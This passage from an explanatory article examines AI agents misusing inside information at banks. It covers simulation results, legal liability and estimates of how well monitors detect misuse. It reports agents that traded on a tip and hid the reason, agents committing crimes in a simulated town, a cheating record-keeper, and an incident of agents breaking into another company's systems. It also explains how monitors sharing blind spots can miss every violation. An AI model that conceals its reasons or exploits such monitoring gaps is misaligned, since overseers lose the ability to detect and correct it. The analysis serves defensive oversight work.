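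Hyland-Wood and colleagues went further by punishing agents after they offended. All the agents in their simulated town used a Grok model, the most violent model in an earlier version. When victims could file a report from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. For comparison, police in New South Wales start legal action within 90 days in about 30% of non-domestic assaults. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs.

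However, the punished agents did not change their behavior, and the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. This result rests mostly on one character, whose instructions encouraged it to offend. It committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Crime stayed at its original level when every action was signed but no rules were enforced. Software that refused forbidden actions blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. The researchers helped design the record system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

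### Punishing the firm instead

Penalties can still influence the people who decide how a firm uses its agents. Suppose misuse by agents earns a bank $1 million a year. At a 14% chance of detection, the expected fine outweighs the gain only if the fine exceeds about $7.1 million. Regulators can raise the chance of detection by punishing weak barriers, which are easier to prove than misuse. If that raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $2 million would be enough.

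The bank keeps the log and may also profit from the misuse it would reveal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a version of this problem by dividing their agents among three organizations, one of which ran the town and kept its records. When that organization was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its system let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false complaints against innocent agents. When the organizations instead shared a record that each checked for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

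The experiment shows what a dishonest record-keeper can do, which is a reason to give an outside auditor a protected copy of the log, especially if the bank's own staff decide which alarms to investigate. It doesn't measure how many banks would be dishonest.

### Who is liable when an agent trades?

In July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model, and Manabat found no example outside the laboratory. Lawyers therefore have to guess how courts would treat such a case, and they disagree about whether existing law is adequate.

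If a banker tells an agent to trade on the merger file, the banker is liable as usual. If nobody told it to, it seems that nobody had the intent to deceive that the offence requires. Michael and colleagues think the SEC could still find that people around the model had intent. An employee who knew that a trading model could misuse confidential deal data, or who deliberately avoided finding out, might have the necessary state of mind, and a court might attribute that employee's knowledge to the firm.

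Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, sees a bigger gap. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he starts from the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without human instruction. He asks whether anything could take the place of intent if a similar crime in the securities markets had no person behind it. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, which summarizes one article in a series by Hall, explains his concern that securities law depends on establishing "who decided what, and why". That is difficult when an agent makes its own plans and carries them out over a long period. According to Davis Polk, Hall's last article calls on Congress to act promptly, instead of leaving regulators to repeat the trial-and-error enforcement they used for cryptocurrencies.

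Insider-trading law is also hard to apply to break-ins, because insider trading normally involves breaching a duty and a hacker may owe no one a duty. Manabat describes *SEC v. Dorozhko*, in which a hacker obtained a healthcare company's unpublished earnings report and traded less than an hour later. The trial court found no liability because he owed no duty to the company or to the people he traded with. The Second Circuit reinstated the SEC's complaint, reasoning that hacking could itself be the fraud. Manabat expects some part of securities law would cover an AI agent that did the same, but doubts the SEC would bring an ordinary insider-trading case.

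Brokers and investment advisers have a separate duty that avoids much of this argument. They must maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information, even if nobody trades on it. Michael and colleagues think this duty may be a more direct risk to firms than an insider-trading charge. If a bank let its trading agent open the merger file and the SEC thought misuse was foreseeable, the bank could face scrutiny without proof that the file had affected a trade.

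The law requires reasonable care, not perfection, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what other firms do. Because industry practice is still developing, no firm can be sure yet which controls are enough. Manabat considers the existing duties insufficient and recommends a separate written policy on AI and insider trading, with frequent audits and human approval of every action the AI selects. Approving every action would be impractical for a million tasks a year, but a bank could require approval for share orders from agents with access to secrets. Manabat also notes that a written policy could help regulators bring cases against the people who use or direct a firm's AI systems. In the *Panuwat* case, the employer's trading policy served as evidence that the employee had breached a duty.

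The SEC's priorities add further uncertainty. In June 2025 it withdrew proposed rules on how brokers and advisers use predictive software, and it has said it will concentrate on traditional insider trading. Manabat thinks firms would be unwise to rely on this, because a later SEC could change course without a change in the law. Michael and colleagues accept that the SEC may be less interested in novel theories such as shadow trading, but see no clear sign that it has lost interest in how firms protect inside information.

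Poelzig and Dittrich propose letting operators of AI systems in Europe avoid liability through "compliance by design". EU law presumes that a company used the inside information it held when an employee traded, but the company can rebut this if it had effective barriers and took reasonable precautions. Their proposal would extend this defence to autonomous AI systems and to individuals who run them. An operator that strictly controlled data, limited access and monitored continuously would not be liable just because its system had traded on inside information.

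This would give firms a good reason to build barriers. But if an agent got around good controls and bought Birch because of the bid, the investors who sold their shares too cheaply might have nobody to hold responsible. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often good controls fail, which nobody knows yet.

AI can also help a defendant who did make the decision to trade, because they can cite a chatbot's analysis as their reason. Axelrod and Engelmyer point out that a defendant could have done much the same with Google searches ten years ago, but that AI makes it easier to produce a coherent case. They suggest that this might create reasonable doubt whichever legal test applies, though a jury would seem to have little reason to care about the analysis if the government only had to prove that the defendant possessed inside information.

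The trader might combine this with the "mosaic" defence, under which an investor may build a picture from public facts and minor private details, provided that no single piece is material inside information. Several prominent defendants have failed with this defence, including the hedge-fund manager Raj Rajaratnam. But Axelrod and Engelmyer expect courts to feel freer to require proof that a trader used inside information, now that the Supreme Court has told them not to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. That would make the chatbot defence more useful. Saved conversations could weaken it, since asking for reasons to buy Birch ten minutes after a tip would suggest that the decision was not independent.

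### A rough estimate

The number of undetected misuses depends on how often agents misuse secrets, how much of their work the firm monitors and how good the monitoring is:

$$U = N \times v \times (1 - m \times d).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks in a year, $v$ is the violation rate per task, $m$ is the share of tasks that the firm monitors, and $d$ is the share of violations in monitored tasks that are detected. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which an agent holds a secret it could profitably misuse, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it misuses the secret.

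The table applies this to a bank whose agents complete a million tasks a year.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) |
| Tasks with a secret worth misusing | 2% (assumed) | 0.5% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) |
| Misuse on those occasions | 37% (measured) | 7% (measured) | 1% (assumed) |
| Share of tasks monitored | 10% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 99.9% (measured) |
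| Detection rate when monitored | 14% (measured) | 50% (assumed) | 94% (measured) |
| **Misuses a year** | 7,400 | 350 | 10 |
| **Undetected misuses a year** | about 7,300 (99%) | 210 (60%) | 0.6 (6%) |

"Measured" here means measured or estimated elsewhere, under conditions that may be very different from the bank's. The 37% and 7% come from the trading simulation, where teams and single agents were told to act lawfully but traded on the tip and kept hiding the reason. Those models are small by current standards, and the researchers planted the temptation deliberately. The pessimistic detection rate is the estimate for human insider trading, which counts only cases that ended in prosecution. The 94% is the share of real information flows that the NeuroTaint software found in invented scenarios, which is probably easier than finding a trade that a secret merely influenced. The 99.9% is the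 share of internal coding traffic that OpenAI has said it monitors. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitoring system.

The pessimistic result is about 12,000 times the optimistic one. Most of that range comes from the number of misuses, which differs by a factor of 740, while the share that goes undetected differs by a factor of only 16. A bank that wants a better estimate should therefore start by counting how often its agents hold a valuable secret while making a decision it could affect. The bank can get that count from context records and the misuse rate from tests with planted secrets.

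Giving agents fewer opportunities to misuse a secret also reduces undetected misuse about as much as greatly improving detection. In the middle case, halving the share of tasks with a usable secret cuts undetected misuses from 210 to 105, while raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% cuts them to 98. The bank can reduce that share by giving more tasks to agents that have never seen the secret, which prevents misuse instead of finding it afterwards.

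Even a better detector can't catch misuse in tasks the bank doesn't monitor. If the bank monitors 80% of tasks, a perfect detector still misses 70 of the 350 misuses. The formula also assumes misuse is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, which is probably too optimistic. Manabat cites an IBM-sponsored study in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs but only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employers. In another survey, 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. If a banker pastes the merger agreement into a personal chatbot account, the bank's logs won't record it.

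If half the misuse in the middle case happens in the unmonitored fifth of the work, the bank detects 25% of misuses instead of 40%, and about 260 go undetected instead of 210.

### The false-alarm problem

The estimate so far ignores false alarms, which can make a good detector hard to use when misuse is rare. Suppose agents misuse a secret in 0.1% of a million tasks, and the bank monitors every task with a detector that finds 80% of misuses and raises a false alarm on 1% of tasks without misuse.

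| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| No alarm | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of about 10,800 alarms are true, or 7.4%. This proportion falls as agents misuse information less often. In the middle case, with 350 misuses, the same detector would raise 280 true alarms among about 10,300. In the optimistic case, with 10 misuses, it would raise 8 among about 10,000, and reviewers who had dismissed hundreds of alarms in a row might well dismiss the true ones too.

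If each alarm took 15 minutes to read, one or two people could get through all 10,790 in a year, or about 2,700 hours of work. It is harder to tell whether a secret influenced a decision, because reading the record often isn't enough to settle it. If the bank replayed every flagged decision 200 times to find out, it would need about 2.2 million extra runs, more than twice the agents' normal workload.

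The bank can reduce the work of investigating alarms by running a second check on each one first. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it keeps 640 of the 800 true alarms and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so about 86% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the bank then misses 360 misuses instead of 200. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that begins with probes of the model's internal activity and adds an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, automated investigation and a human response.

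The improvement will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, an internal probe and an AI reviewer might both wrongly flag an agent that bought Birch shares after reading a public rumour, and the second check would then do little to clear it.

False-alarm rates can be below 1%. Tarre reports that OpenAI's system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none of the highest severity, in tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, and many came from deliberate tests. But the system looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with security and compliance rules, such as an attempt to get round a restriction. Such behaviour is usually easier to recognize than an ordinary share order that depended on a secret. A low alert rate also does not show how much the system missed.

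### Repeated misuse and shared blind spots

An agent that keeps misusing secrets is much more likely to get caught than one that does it once. If each violation has an independent chance $d$ of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of $n$ violations is

$$1 - (1-d)^n.$$

At $d = 14\%$, the bank has a 53% chance of detecting at least one violation if there are five, 78% if there are ten and 95% if there are twenty. On average, the first violation it detects would be about the seventh.

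This helps a bank police agents more than it helps regulators police people. If twenty human insiders each trade once, catching one usually does little to stop the others. Twenty copies of an agent with the same model and instructions are closer to one offender with twenty violations. When the bank catches one copy and finds out why it misused the secret, it can change the instructions, remove the access or replace the model for all of them. A low detection rate per violation could then be tolerable, provided that each violation did limited harm and the bank investigated the cause instead of just cancelling the trade.

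However, this calculation assumes that each violation has an independent chance of being caught, and the similarity between copies of an agent undermines that assumption. Suppose the bank's monitor always catches agents that copy a secret into a message and never catches agents that silently let a secret affect a decision. If 14% of misuse involves copying, the monitor's average detection rate is 14%. But if all the bank's agents misuse secrets silently, the monitor will miss all twenty violations for the same reason.

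The average detection rate is 14% in every row of the next table, but the chance of exposing an agent after 20 violations differs greatly between rows.

| How detection varies between kinds of agent | Chance of at least one detection in 20 violations |
|---|---|
| 14% for every kind | 95% |
| 28% for half of them, 0% for the other half | 50% |
| 100% for 14% of them, 0% for the rest | 14% |

A weakness in surveillance lets some human insiders escape detection but seldom all of them, because they have different habits. Some brag, some trade too much and some use a relative's account. Identical AI agents tend to behave alike, so one weakness can hide every violation by a whole fleet of them.

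A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks is more likely to share their blind spots. For example, another copy of Claude might well accept the explanation, described earlier, that Claude had only used a customer's subscription plan internally. Having different models review one another should help, and so should using methods that fail in different ways, such as text searches, replay, and comparing agents that have read a secret with agents that have not.

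Shared blind spots also make a year without detections weaker evidence that agents are following the rules. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its agents are misusing secrets about 20 times a year, and its monitor finds nothing. If detections are independent, the bank should lower that chance to about 5%. If the monitor always catches some kinds of agent and never catches the rest, as in the last row of the table, the bank should lower it only to 46%. The bank can find out which case applies by planting many kinds of misuse in test runs and checking whether the monitor misses a few of every kind or all of one kind.
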